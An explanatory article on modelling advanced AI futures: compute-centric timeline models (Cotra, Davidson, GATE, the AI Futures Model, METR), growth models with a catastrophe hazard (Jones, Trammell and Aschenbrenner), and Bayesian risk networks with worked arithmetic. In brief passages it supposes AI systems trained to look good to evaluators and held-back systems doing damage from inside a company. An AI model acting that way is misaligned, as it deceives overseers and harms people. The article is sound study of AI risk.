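# Argument maps and causal risk models alongside compute and growth models of advanced AI

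## Two ways to model the future of advanced AI

Researchers use two families of models to study the future of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Compute-centric models and economic growth models forecast when AI will reach a given level of ability and how quickly it will improve from there. Researchers use the second family, argument maps and Bayesian networks, to identify what would have to go wrong for AI to cause a catastrophe and to estimate how probable each step is.

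Some questions need both kinds of model, such as how likely a catastrophe becomes if AI systems take over AI research in 2027. A compute-centric model uses computing power, spending and algorithmic efficiency to forecast when AI capabilities will arrive and how fast they will advance. The AI Futures Model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), forecasts arrival dates for milestones from the full automation of coding to superintelligence. Partly on the basis of that model, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that an AI good enough to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive during 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. Nine months earlier, the evaluation group METR had forecast a date about five years later in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*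 (2026), using eight parameters compared with the AI Futures Model's 33. A growth model projects how economic output will change as machines take over more of the work.

None of these outputs is a probability of catastrophe. Lifland and colleagues also judge that companies are not on track to align such a system, that is, to get it to pursue the goals its developers intend, but this judgement did not come from the simulations. More computing power would not produce a probability of catastrophe, because a capability does no harm by itself. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, class capabilities as sources of risk rather than as risks, since the harm also depends on what people do with a system and on how vulnerable their targets are.

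A risk network covers that second stretch. It gives the probability of an outcome under stated conditions, such as alignment being hard or a release being rushed. It can also include variables for governance, meaning the laws, agreements and company rules that constrain who builds and releases AI systems. It usually doesn't include dates, so a modeller who wants the probability that AI takes over research in 2027 has to get that number from another source.

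### A network with three variables

A small example has three yes-or-no variables: whether alignment is hard, whether a company deploys its most capable system widely, and whether a catastrophe follows. An arrow runs from alignment to deployment because a company that keeps finding problems in testing is more likely to hold back. Arrows also run from both alignment and deployment to catastrophe. All the numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

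The numbers attached to such a diagram are conditional probabilities. The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the probability of A assuming B is true, and it equals P(A and B) divided by P(B). A variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it, and its conditional probability table lists the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. A Bayesian network consists of the diagram and one such table for each variable, and following its arrows must never lead back to the starting variable.

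Alignment has no parents, so its table has a single number, a 50% chance that alignment is hard. Deployment has one parent, alignment, and the company deploys with probability 40% if alignment is hard and 80% if it is easy. Catastrophe has two parents and therefore four entries, listed in the fourth column below. Even a system the company holds back carries some risk, since thieves might steal it or it might do damage from inside the company.

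| Alignment | Deployed? | Probability of this case | Catastrophe, given this case | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Yes | 50% × 40% = 20% | 30% | 6.0% |
| Hard | No | 50% × 60% = 30% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Easy | Yes | 50% × 80% = 40% | 2% | 0.8% |
| Easy | No | 50% × 20% = 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| All cases | | 100% | | **8.4%** |

The four cases cover every possibility without overlapping, so their products add up to the overall probability of catastrophe, 8.4%. The first row accounts for nearly three quarters of that.

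A network of three variables that all connect to one another needs seven numbers, the same as a plain list of the eight possible worlds (the eighth probability follows from the rest). Larger networks can need far fewer numbers than a list. Twenty yes-or-no variables have over a million joint combinations, but if none has more than three parents, 160 numbers are enough. In *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models* (2009), Judea Pearl, who coined the term "Bayesian network" in 1985, gives this saving as one of the main reasons for using graphs. The saving disappears for a variable with many parents, because each extra yes-or-no parent doubles the size of its table. For a variable with ten parents, someone has to fill in 1,024 rows.

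The ban on loops is awkward for modeling AI, where one company's haste makes a rival hurry, which makes the first company hurry more. Poole and Mackworth's textbook chapter *Probabilistic Causal Models* gives the usual remedy, which is to give each variable a date. One company's haste this year then affects its rival's haste next year, which removes the loop but makes the network larger. A network can also mix yes-or-no variables with continuous ones, as *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) points out, so an arrival date could be a variable.

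The 8.4% can also be estimated with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer runs a model many times with random inputs. Each run begins with a coin toss for alignment. If the result is "hard", deployment happens with probability 40%. The computer then randomly determines whether a catastrophe occurs, using the probability in the matching table entry. Ten thousand runs yield about 840 catastrophes, plus or minus about 55. Simulation is unnecessary for three variables, but it gives an approximation for large networks, where the exact sum can become impractical to compute.

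Simulation can also account for uncertainty about the probabilities in the tables. Suppose the 30% in the first row is a guess, and anything from 10% to 50% seems equally plausible. The computer can draw a new value from that range on each pass and recalculate the result. The answer then ranges from 4.4% to 12.4%, with the average still at 8.4%. That spread represents second-order uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what probability to assign.

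To condition on an observation, a modeller discards the runs that do not match it. Of the ten thousand runs, about 6,000 include deployment, and about 680 of those end in catastrophe, so the probability of catastrophe given deployment is 11.3%. Lifland and colleagues did the same with their much larger model, keeping only the simulated futures in which AI was already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. In those futures, the median date for the fully automated research staff was February 2027. Even in their most aggressive forecaster's version of the model from three months before, such a speed-up had less than a 4% chance, so the median is based on a small fraction of the original runs.

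### What an arrow can mean

Diagrams of AI risk look alike on the page, but their authors draw arrows for at least three different purposes.

An argument map is a diagram of how claims bear on one another, with arrows marking support. An arrow might run from "Training rewards a system for looking good to its evaluators" to "alignment is hard", and "AI tools will do much of the alignment research" might appear as an objection to that conclusion. Some premises support a conclusion separately, others only in combination. The map needs no numbers, and it can include claims that have no frequency or date, such as a claim about what a company owes the public. If a critic refutes the premise about training, readers have less reason to believe that alignment is hard, but alignment itself does not become easier.

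Other arrows mark evidence, meaning that learning the value of one variable changes the probability of another. Most arrows in the map of the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, which charts the debate about AI catastrophe, have this meaning, and only some of them are also causal. The inference can run from an effect back to its cause. In Pearl's example, a burglar alarm goes off in 95% of break-ins and has a 1% chance of sounding for some other reason on any given night. If burglars visit one house in ten thousand on a given night, hearing the alarm raises the probability of a burglary almost a hundredfold, but only to 0.94%. A failed safety test is likewise evidence about one of its possible causes, the difficulty of alignment. How much it should change an estimate of that difficulty depends on how often systems fail the test when alignment is easy.

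A causal arrow is a stronger claim. Poole and Mackworth call one variable a direct cause of another if intervening on the first, with everything else held constant, can affect the second. Rain is a direct cause of mud because making it rain would create mud, while creating mud would not make it rain.

The arrows in a Bayesian network may or may not represent causes, and Pearl's own writings do not settle the matter with a single definition. In *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning*, Pearl introduces the links as causal influences. In the later book chapter, Pearl allows that the diagram may show only which variables are independent of which, and that a modeller can then build it in any order. For example, the three-variable network can be rebuilt starting with catastrophe, which has a probability of 8.4%. An arrow runs from catastrophe to deployment, with a table that gives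 deployment a probability of 81% if there is a catastrophe and 58% if there is none. Arrows then run from both to alignment, with a table to match. The new network gives every combination the same probability as the old one, so no amount of observations could distinguish them, even though the new arrows are absurd as causes. *Bayesian Networks Aren’t Necessarily Causal* reorders a network about rain and slippery pavements by hand in a similar way, and also ends with valid tables and arrows that make no causal sense.

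### Seeing and doing

The difference matters when someone wants to act. In Pearl's example, people run a garden sprinkler mostly in the dry season. Someone who sees the sprinkler on can infer that the season is dry and that it probably has not rained, but not if they turned it on themselves. To calculate the effect of an action, a modeller deletes the arrows into the variable that the action sets, fixes that variable's value, and leaves every other probability table unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) calls this deletion "breaking" the arrows.

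Suppose a regulator in the invented network can either compel or forbid deployment. Either order removes the arrow from alignment to deployment, so the chance that alignment is hard stays at 50%. Under compelled deployment, the probability of catastrophe is half of 30% plus half of 2%, or 16%. Under a ban, it is half of 5% plus half of 1%, or 3%.

| | Catastrophe if deployed | Catastrophe if not deployed | Difference |
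|---|---|---|---|
| Observing what the company chose | 11.3% | 4% | 7.3 points |
| Imposing the choice | 16% | 3% | 13 points |

The observed gap is smaller because the company was already choosing with some care. Its decision to deploy suggests that testing went well, which lowers the chance that alignment is hard from one half to one third. An outsider who compared companies that deployed with those that did not would underestimate the effect of a ban by over two fifths. In other causal structures, the observed relation even has the opposite sign from the causal effect. Poole and Mackworth describe a possible model of drug use in which people who take marijuana are more likely to take hard drugs, because both habits share a cause, but giving someone marijuana would make them less likely to take hard drugs, an effect that data on which drugs people take could not reveal.

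The reversed network performs even worse. It places catastrophe upstream of deployment, so breaking the arrow into deployment leaves the probability of catastrophe at 8.4% whatever the regulator does. A reader who took its arrows as causal would conclude that a ban is useless, even though its tables fit every observation perfectly. Evidential arrows are enough for forecasting, but estimating the effect of a policy requires causal arrows, which rest on assumptions about mechanism that can't be derived from observed frequencies alone.

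An influence diagram is a Bayesian network with an added node for each choice that somebody controls and another for how much the results are worth. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) used such diagrams to mark where an intervention might avert a disaster, together with fault trees, which trace a disaster back to the combinations of events that could produce it. In the invented case, if a catastrophe is worth −100 units and deployment adds 10, deploying is worth 10 − 16 = −6 on average and holding back is worth −3, so the regulator should hold back. If the regulator had mistakenly used the observed figures, the values would have been −1.3 and −4, and deploying would have looked better.

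Unlike other arrows, an arrow into a choice node shows what the decision-maker knows when choosing. If a perfect test revealed beforehand whether alignment is hard, the regulator would deploy in the easy case, for a value of 10 − 2 = 8, and hold back in the hard case, for a value of −5. The average would rise from −3 to 1.5, so the test is worth up to 4.5 units.

"If AI systems take over AI research in 2027" can mean either learning that this has happened (seeing) or a company making it happen (doing). Learning that it had happened would also tell us that no government had prevented it. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI Futures Model, made this explicit in August 2026, when it announced that its forecasts assume development as fast as is technically feasible. A risk network that uses one of those dates and also has a variable for government action must set that variable to agree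 with the assumption. The same update added a simulation of the leading company's training runs, partly so that the group could estimate how a cut in computing power would affect the pace of progress. The link from computing power to progress is causal, but it ends at a date or a speed. Whether a delay would make anyone safer depends on the causal links that follow.

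## What compute-based models calculate

A compute-centric model estimates when AI will reach a given capability by comparing the computing power that capability would require with the computing power developers will have in each future year. Early models projected the available computing power from past trends, while later ones make it depend partly on AI itself, because systems that can do some of the research make the next improvement arrive sooner.

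### From a compute requirement to a date

Most of these models descend from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on "biological anchors". Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a single AI model whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one arithmetic step by a computer. Nobody knew how many steps such training would take, so Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and estimated the computation behind it. There is more than one way to count that. A summary by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gives six, with the weight Cotra put on each:

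| Anchor | What it counts | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a network with the brain's processing power, horizon up to 1,000 seconds | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The same processing power, but only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Horizon from 1,000 to 1 million seconds | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
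| Neural network, long horizon | Horizon from 1 million to 1 billion seconds | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six figures are far too low. The horizon is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the network better or worse. Cotra called it the largest source of uncertainty because it could be anything from one second to a billion seconds (about 32 years).

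On the supply side, Cotra multiplied three trends. Algorithms double in efficiency every two to three years, the price of computation halves about every two and a half years, and after 2025 spending on the largest training run doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy. Together, these trends make the largest affordable training run grow tenfold about every two and a half years. The short-horizon and long-horizon anchors differ by a factor of 100,000, a gap that takes about 13 years to close, or longer once spending reaches its cap. For each year, the model adds up the probabilities of all the compute requirements a developer could afford by then. The total is about 8% for 2030, 47% for 2050 and 78% for 2100. Cotra rounded the median of 2052 to 2050.

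Those trends continued at the same pace whatever AI could do. Tom Davidson dropped that assumption in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a 2023 draft report. He kept the training requirement but split AI research, on both software and hardware, into many tasks that AI gradually takes over as training runs grow. Each automated task adds to the research effort, so effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows faster. If a new method needs half the operations for the same result, each operation counts double.

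Davidson's most important input is the gap between the training run for an AI that can do 20% of tasks and the run for one that can do them all. The report's page at Open Philanthropy, the foundation Davidson wrote it for, gives a best guess of a factor of 10,000. The report uses a semi-endogenous growth model of research, in which investment improves technology but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. The median time to cross the gap was three years. Davidson expected significantly superhuman AI within another year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. On Cotra's trends, crossing the same gap would have taken about ten years. Davidson's model crosses it faster because of rising investment and automated research. Epoch AI coded the model for Davidson, and readers can rerun it with their own parameters in Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff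 Speeds*.

### Adding the rest of the economy

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) joins a compute-centric model to a growth model of the world economy. In the combined model, AI raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more AI, including larger training runs.

Investors in GATE can buy computing hardware, or they can fund research that makes hardware or software more efficient. Software efficiency, S, follows this equation, and hardware efficiency has one of the same form:

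growth rate of S = θ × I^λ ÷ S^φ

I is yearly spending on software research, λ sets how much extra spending helps, θ is a constant for the overall pace, and φ sets how much harder improvements become as software gets better. With φ at 0.5, once software is four times as efficient, it improves at half the rate for the same spending. Growth slows further near a ceiling that the user chooses. In hardware, rapid expansion costs disproportionately more, the stock of chips decays by about 30% a year, and the need to shed heat limits the world's usable computing power to 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year.

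The next step uses effective compute to calculate the share of tasks that AI automates. This share stays at its starting level until training runs come within a set factor of the effective compute needed for full automation, then rises by an equal amount with every tenfold increase in compute. In an invented example, if full automation needs 10³⁶ FLOP, the set factor is 10,000, and AI starts with 10% of tasks, then a run of 10³⁴ FLOP is halfway through the range on a logarithmic scale and AI automates 55% of tasks. Developers can also get more out of a smaller model by running it for longer on each task. In one of GATE's examples, 100 times as much computing at run time substitutes for ten times as much in training.

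Tasks are complements in GATE, so a shortage of any one of them holds back output. Suppose AI can do half of all tasks in unlimited quantity, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half. If the displaced workers can't change jobs, the economy's effective labour doubles. If they all move to the remaining tasks, it quadruples. With 90% of tasks automated, effective labour rises tenfold in the first case and a hundredfold in the second. GATE's users can choose either extreme assumption about whether workers change jobs.

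In GATE, an imaginary "social planner" makes all investment decisions to maximize the present value of consumption. In the basic version, the planner foresees exactly what each training run will automate. An optional setting gives the planner several possible automation curves, some of which level off before AI can do everything, and the planner rules out curves as evidence comes in. This uncertainty tends to reduce or delay investment. Users can also explore uncertainty by changing parameters, for example from median values to the 5th or 95th percentile of published estimates. The model's results include world output, consumption, the size of the largest training run and the share of tasks automated. GATE leaves out AI's effect on research in other fields, so general productivity stays constant.

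### One company's research, in three stages

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) leaves out the wider economy and models research at the leading AI company in much finer detail. It also bases its estimate of the compute needed to automate coding on a benchmark instead of the human brain. The benchmark is METR's "time horizon", the length of coding task, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. The forecasters guess what horizon would be enough to automate coding, then extrapolate the trend to estimate the effective compute needed to reach it.

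The first stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace the company's entire coding staff. Until then, the share of coding tasks AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, and human coders do the rest. By default, a hundred times as much coding labour in parallel is equivalent to only a tenfold gain in speed. The company also needs computing power to run the experiments its coders write, so extra coding labour helps less and less as a shortage of chips delays those experiments.

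This stage is very sensitive to the shape of the trend. On a superexponential trend, each doubling of the time horizon takes less effective compute than the one before. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, preferred that shape. Switching to a plain exponential, with the other parameters unchanged, delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. METR found that changing only the parameter for this effect could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

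The second stage automates research taste, the AI Futures Project's term for skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. At the default settings, one of the very best human researchers gets 3.7 times as much value from an experiment as the median researcher. AI's taste improves with effective compute. At first AI replaces only the weakest researchers, so the company's overall taste improves slowly, then faster as AI overtakes the rest. The stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best human researcher's taste and can run AI research without people.

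In the third stage, the AI improves itself. The milestones in this stage include AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last is superintelligence, which exceeds the best humans by twice the margin between them and the median professional. In some simulations, AI advances from the Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence in months, while in others progress stalls until the company has more computing power.

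### When the feedback accelerates

The equation for software efficiency has the same form as GATE's, but with research effort, R, in place of money:

growth rate of S = R ÷ S^β

R is research taste multiplied by experiment throughput, the rate at which the company completes experiments. The exponent β, like GATE's φ, sets how fast improvements become harder to find. Multiplying both sides by S gives the more usual form, dS/dt = R × S^(1−β). The feedback comes through R. Better software makes the AI more capable, and a more capable AI has better taste and learns more from each experiment.

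Holding computing power and coding fixed isolates this loop. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(m−β), where m is the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. Growth accelerates if m is larger than β and slows if it is smaller. In the median case of December 2025, β was 0.315 and m was 0.248. One doubling of software efficiency then improves taste by 19% but raises the effort needed for the same growth rate by 24%, so growth slows by about 4.5%. Taste doubles after about four doublings of software efficiency. By then growth is 17% slower, and the next doubling of taste takes 1.2 times as long. This ratio, called b, equals 2^(β/m − 1).

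Suppose the first doubling of taste takes six months. The rest follow from b:

| b | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Months for a 32-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (median case) | 6.0 | 7.2 | 8.6 | 10.4 | 12.4 | 44.6 |
| 1.0 (steady) | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 30.0 |
| 0.7 (accelerating) | 6.0 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 16.6 |

If b is 0.7, any number of doublings fits within 20 months. That is impossible, so the model also limits how good an AI can become, and growth slows near those limits. The AI Futures Project calls a value of b below 1 a taste-only singularity. This occurred in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% b was below 0.7, which was roughly its value in the group's previous model.

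Progress can continue even with a value above 1, because companies keep buying chips. Suppose extra hardware doubles experiment throughput every two years. If taste never improved, software efficiency would eventually double about 1.6 times a year (0.5 ÷ 0.315). If taste improved at the median rate, efficiency would eventually double about 7.5 times a year (0.5 ÷ (0.315 − 0.248)), although growth would take years to reach that rate, and efficiency might hit the limits first.

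Much of the disagreement about takeoff speed is about what belongs in R. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses a similar test, in which progress accelerates if and only if a parameter r is above 1. In the taste-only case r is m ÷ β, but Forethought's version also accounts for the losses when more researchers work in parallel. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compared past software progress with the growth of the research workforce and found that software had probably improved faster than the effort behind it grew, which favours acceleration. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses almost the same equation, but with experiment compute as the only research input. AI labour therefore cannot raise R, so an explosion from software alone is impossible by assumption. The paper justifies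 this choice by arguing that compute may be the main bottleneck and that the simplification makes the forecast easier to calculate.

### Uncertainty and the 2026 revisions

Data support only some of the AI Futures Model's parameters, and the rest are intuitive guesses. Each forecaster therefore supplies a distribution for every parameter, and a Monte Carlo simulation turns these distributions into a range of dates. Some parameters are correlated, so when coding improves quickly in a simulated future, research taste tends to as well.

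The forecasters then adjust the results by hand. In December 2025 Eli Lifland's simulations gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, which Lifland moved to mid-2032 to allow for undiscovered mistakes and shortages of training data. The adjusted distribution put 80% of the probability between mid-2027 and 2085. Lifland also adjusted the takeoff forecast to be faster, raising the chance of superintelligence within three years of the Automated Coder from 43% to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy. A date from this source may be simulated or adjusted, so it is worth checking which before using it.

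The revisions in 2026 changed both the inputs and the method. In the spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the estimated doubling time of the time horizon from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one. His median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved to mid-2030.

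In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added two alternatives to the time horizon in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. One extrapolates the leading company's revenue. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. In its simplest form, the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a requirement of 20 for the Automated Coder. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. The three methods gave similar dates, which the AI Futures Project found mildly encouraging. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the parameters for all three methods and acknowledged that they might have unknowingly favoured their existing views. The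 August version also simulates training runs, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely, because better software has its full effect only after the company has trained a new model with it.

In November Lifland and colleagues kept the model and filtered its simulations for a 1.7-fold speed-up. They derived that figure from METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. When Lifland and colleagues also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the forecast dates moved later, because the rise from 1.2 to 1.7 was slower than in most simulations that passed the first filter. They also tried several simple extrapolations, which put the Superhuman AI Researcher between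 July 2027 and mid-2028.

Such a filter can correct parameters without testing the structure that all the simulations share. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that the AI Futures Model treats the step from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that surpasses experts in every field as one more stage of AI research. Sceptics of short timelines expect that step to depend on things outside the laboratory, such as collecting data in other fields. A measured speed-up in AI research is no evidence about whether they are right. The objection affects dates for superintelligence much more than dates for automated research. The AI Futures Project had itself described the model's conversion from research ability to general ability as very rough.

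### The same forecast with eight parameters

METR's alternative, by Thomas Kwa, merges coding and research taste into a single share of automated work, f:

growth rate of S = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ ÷ S^β

L is human research labour and C is computing power, and both follow paths set in advance. The exponents α and ζ give the returns to each. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so when AI can do 90% of the work, human labour is ten times as effective. The share of the work that AI can do, f, follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, approaching 100% without reaching it.

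In the middle of Kwa's ranges, α is about 0.21, so labour has a weak effect on research output. Going from 50% to 99% automation makes human labour go 50 times as far but raises output only 2.3-fold if computing power and S are unchanged. Most of the progress therefore depends on hardware growth and the existing pace of software research. In a hand calculation with mid-range values, automation starts at 37.5% in January 2026, and reaching 99% takes a two-million-fold increase in effective compute. Software was improving fivefold a year and hardware was growing 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. At that constant rate, automation reaches 99% after 5.7 years, in September 2031. The full simulation gives a median date of 2032. In it, hardware growth slows around 2030 and ideas get harder to find, but automation speeds up research.

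Kwa drew the parameters independently from triangular distributions, in which values near the middle of the range are the most likely. The two that matter most are β and the gain in effective compute needed to raise automation from 50% to 73%, which ranges from about 4.5-fold to 67-fold. METR concluded that the AI Futures Model's results are fairly robust to simplification. However, the two forecasts aren't independent, because Kwa began with that model and took many parameter values from existing forecasts. Kwa's simpler model has no separate variable for research taste, so it gives a date for automated research but no reliable takeoff speed after that.

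### What the models can pass to a risk network

Four outputs are useful as inputs elsewhere:

- Milestone dates, as a full timeline distribution. The milestones differ from model to model: affordable training for Cotra, a share of tasks for GATE and METR, and named research abilities for the AI Futures Project.
- Takeoff duration, such as Davidson's years from 20% to 100% of tasks or the AI Futures Model's years from the Automated Coder to superintelligence. In the latter, early dates tend to go with fast takeoffs, so the two should come from the same simulation run.
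- Computing power by actor. This is the thinnest of the four, because GATE has a single world stock and the AI Futures Model follows only the leading company. A risk network that needs the gap between rivals has to estimate it separately.
- Research speed-up, the factor by which AI accelerates AI progress at a given date. It is also the output that observers can check soonest.

None of the compute-based models has a variable for whether alignment is hard, whether a given system is aligned, or how much is invested in safety. A misaligned AI researcher therefore contributes as much to progress as an aligned one. Halstead suggested in August that poor alignment might hold back automated coding, but only as a consideration outside the model. The AI Futures Model divides a company's computing power among training, experiments and automated coders in fixed proportions, with no separate share for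 safety, and its forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown. GATE's planner uses AI wherever it pays and values only consumption, without weighing the risk of a catastrophe, which growth models with a hazard rate do include. None of the compute-based models includes theft, warning incidents or the reactions of rival developers.

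## Economic growth models that include a risk of catastrophe

Some economists model growth and survival together by adding a hazard rate, the chance per year that a catastrophe happens given that it hasn't happened yet. At a constant hazard δ, the probability of surviving T years is e^(−δT), so even a hazard of 1% a year leaves a 67% chance of surviving 40 years.

### Jones's stopping rule

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a society should run an AI that makes it richer but might kill everyone. Each year of use raises consumption per person at a rate g of 10%, about five times the normal American rate, and exposes everyone to the hazard δ. To keep the problem simple, Jones lets all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which the survivors consume the same amount for ever. The only choice is T, the number of years of use. The best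 moment to stop is when

v(c) = g ÷ δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life at consumption level c, as a multiple of a year's consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for Americans today, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and consumption per person is around $40,000. This multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra money matters less to them.

How quickly it rises depends on γ, the curvature of utility, which sets how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as consumption grows. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, without limit. If γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, however much consumption grows.

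Suppose the hazard is 1% a year. Then g ÷ δ is 10, and society should run the AI until v(c) rises from 6 to 10. If γ is 2 and today's consumption is set to 1, Jones's formula becomes v(c) = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is 11/7, or about 1.57. At 10% growth, that takes about 4.5 years. If γ is 1, the formula is v(c) = 6 + log c, and consumption has to grow about 55-fold.

| γ | Rise in consumption | Years of use | Risk of extinction |
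|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57-fold | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27-fold | 2.4 | 2% |

At a hazard of 2%, g ÷ δ is 5, which is below 6, so the best choice is not to start, whichever γ applies. Jones made up both hazards and thinks either could be right, so the rule is more useful for showing what the decision depends on than for making it.

Longer lives affect the acceptable risk more than faster growth does. In a second model, the risk comes all at once when society adopts the AI, and Jones calculates the largest risk worth taking. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, growth is either 10% or infinite, and mortality either stays the same or halves.

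| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Most of the jump comes from a lower discount rate. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year for impatience (net of births) and another 1% for mortality. Halving mortality cuts the total from 2% to 1.5%, which makes a constant stream of well-being worth a third more, and a planner would accept a 25% risk of losing everything for that gain alone. Giving more weight to the future strengthens the effect. With γ at 2, infinite consumption and a much lower discount rate, the acceptable risk falls from 7% to 3% if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but rises from 30% to 91% if it does.

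These figures assume that a 10% chance of human extinction is no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones notes that many people would disagree, and that their view could lead to lower limits. The model also assumes that going without AI is perfectly safe, and that neither research nor waiting can reduce the risk. A forum post, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, added the option of a pause. In August 2025 its author found a programming error, and the corrected code makes a pause optimal in some cases that the original missed.

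### How much to spend on safety

Jones dropped the assumption of a fixed risk in a second paper. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes it for granted that companies will develop AI and lets society pay to make it safer. If society spends a share x of its income on safety, the risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ × e^(−αx)

The risk without any spending is δ₀, φ is the share of it that spending can remove, and α sets how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. In the baseline case, everyone faces a one-time risk of 1% ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year of GDP would remove half of the removable part.

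US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. In the baseline case, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3%. The baseline case places no value on future generations, and counting one generation the same size as the present population raises the best level of spending to 29.5% of GDP.

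The willingness to pay is based on values of life that governments already use, but nobody knows how much the spending would reduce the risk. If spending a year's GDP removed only 20% of the removable risk, the optimal share of GDP to spend would fall to 7.2%. If it removed 80%, the share would also fall, to 12.5%, because less money would be enough. Spending nothing becomes optimal when the first dollar reduces risk too little, which by Jones's approximation happens once spending is five times less effective than in the baseline.

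Jones also ran a Monte Carlo simulation, with δ₀ anywhere from 0% to 2% and φ anywhere from 0 to 1. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. Those fractions depend on the ranges, which Jones chose by judgement. Raising the upper limit for δ₀ to 10% reduces the fraction of runs in which optimal spending is zero to 13%.

### When faster growth lowers the total risk

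Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, question whether there is a trade-off between growth and survival. They first assume that the hazard, the risk of catastrophe per year, depends only on how advanced technology is. The total risk is the area under the hazard curve over time, and faster progress reduces it by shortening the time spent at each dangerous level of technology. If a level carries a hazard of 1% a year, passing through it in five years instead of ten halves the risk from that level. Halting technological progress is the worst policy, because the hazard then continues forever and a catastrophe eventually becomes certain.

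That argument requires every technology that affects the risk to speed up together. In one of their counterexamples, the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by (1 + t)^(−2), where t is time in years and the second factor represents safety measures that improve on their own schedule. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the area under the hazard curve is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5 and the safety schedule is unchanged, the area is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Speeding up AI capabilities without speeding up safety research resembles this second case more than a general acceleration.

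In the main model of "Existential Risk and Growth", society chooses how much to spend on safety. Consumption is A × x, where A is the level of technology and x is the share of potential consumption left after safety measures. The hazard is proportional to A^α × x^β, so it rises with better technology and falls when society gives up consumption. A poor society consumes everything it can. As it gets richer, an extra dollar of consumption adds less to well-being and the future is worth more, so it spends a growing share on safety. The hazard therefore rises and then falls, following an "existential risk Kuznets curve" similar to the one on which pollution first rises and later falls as countries develop.

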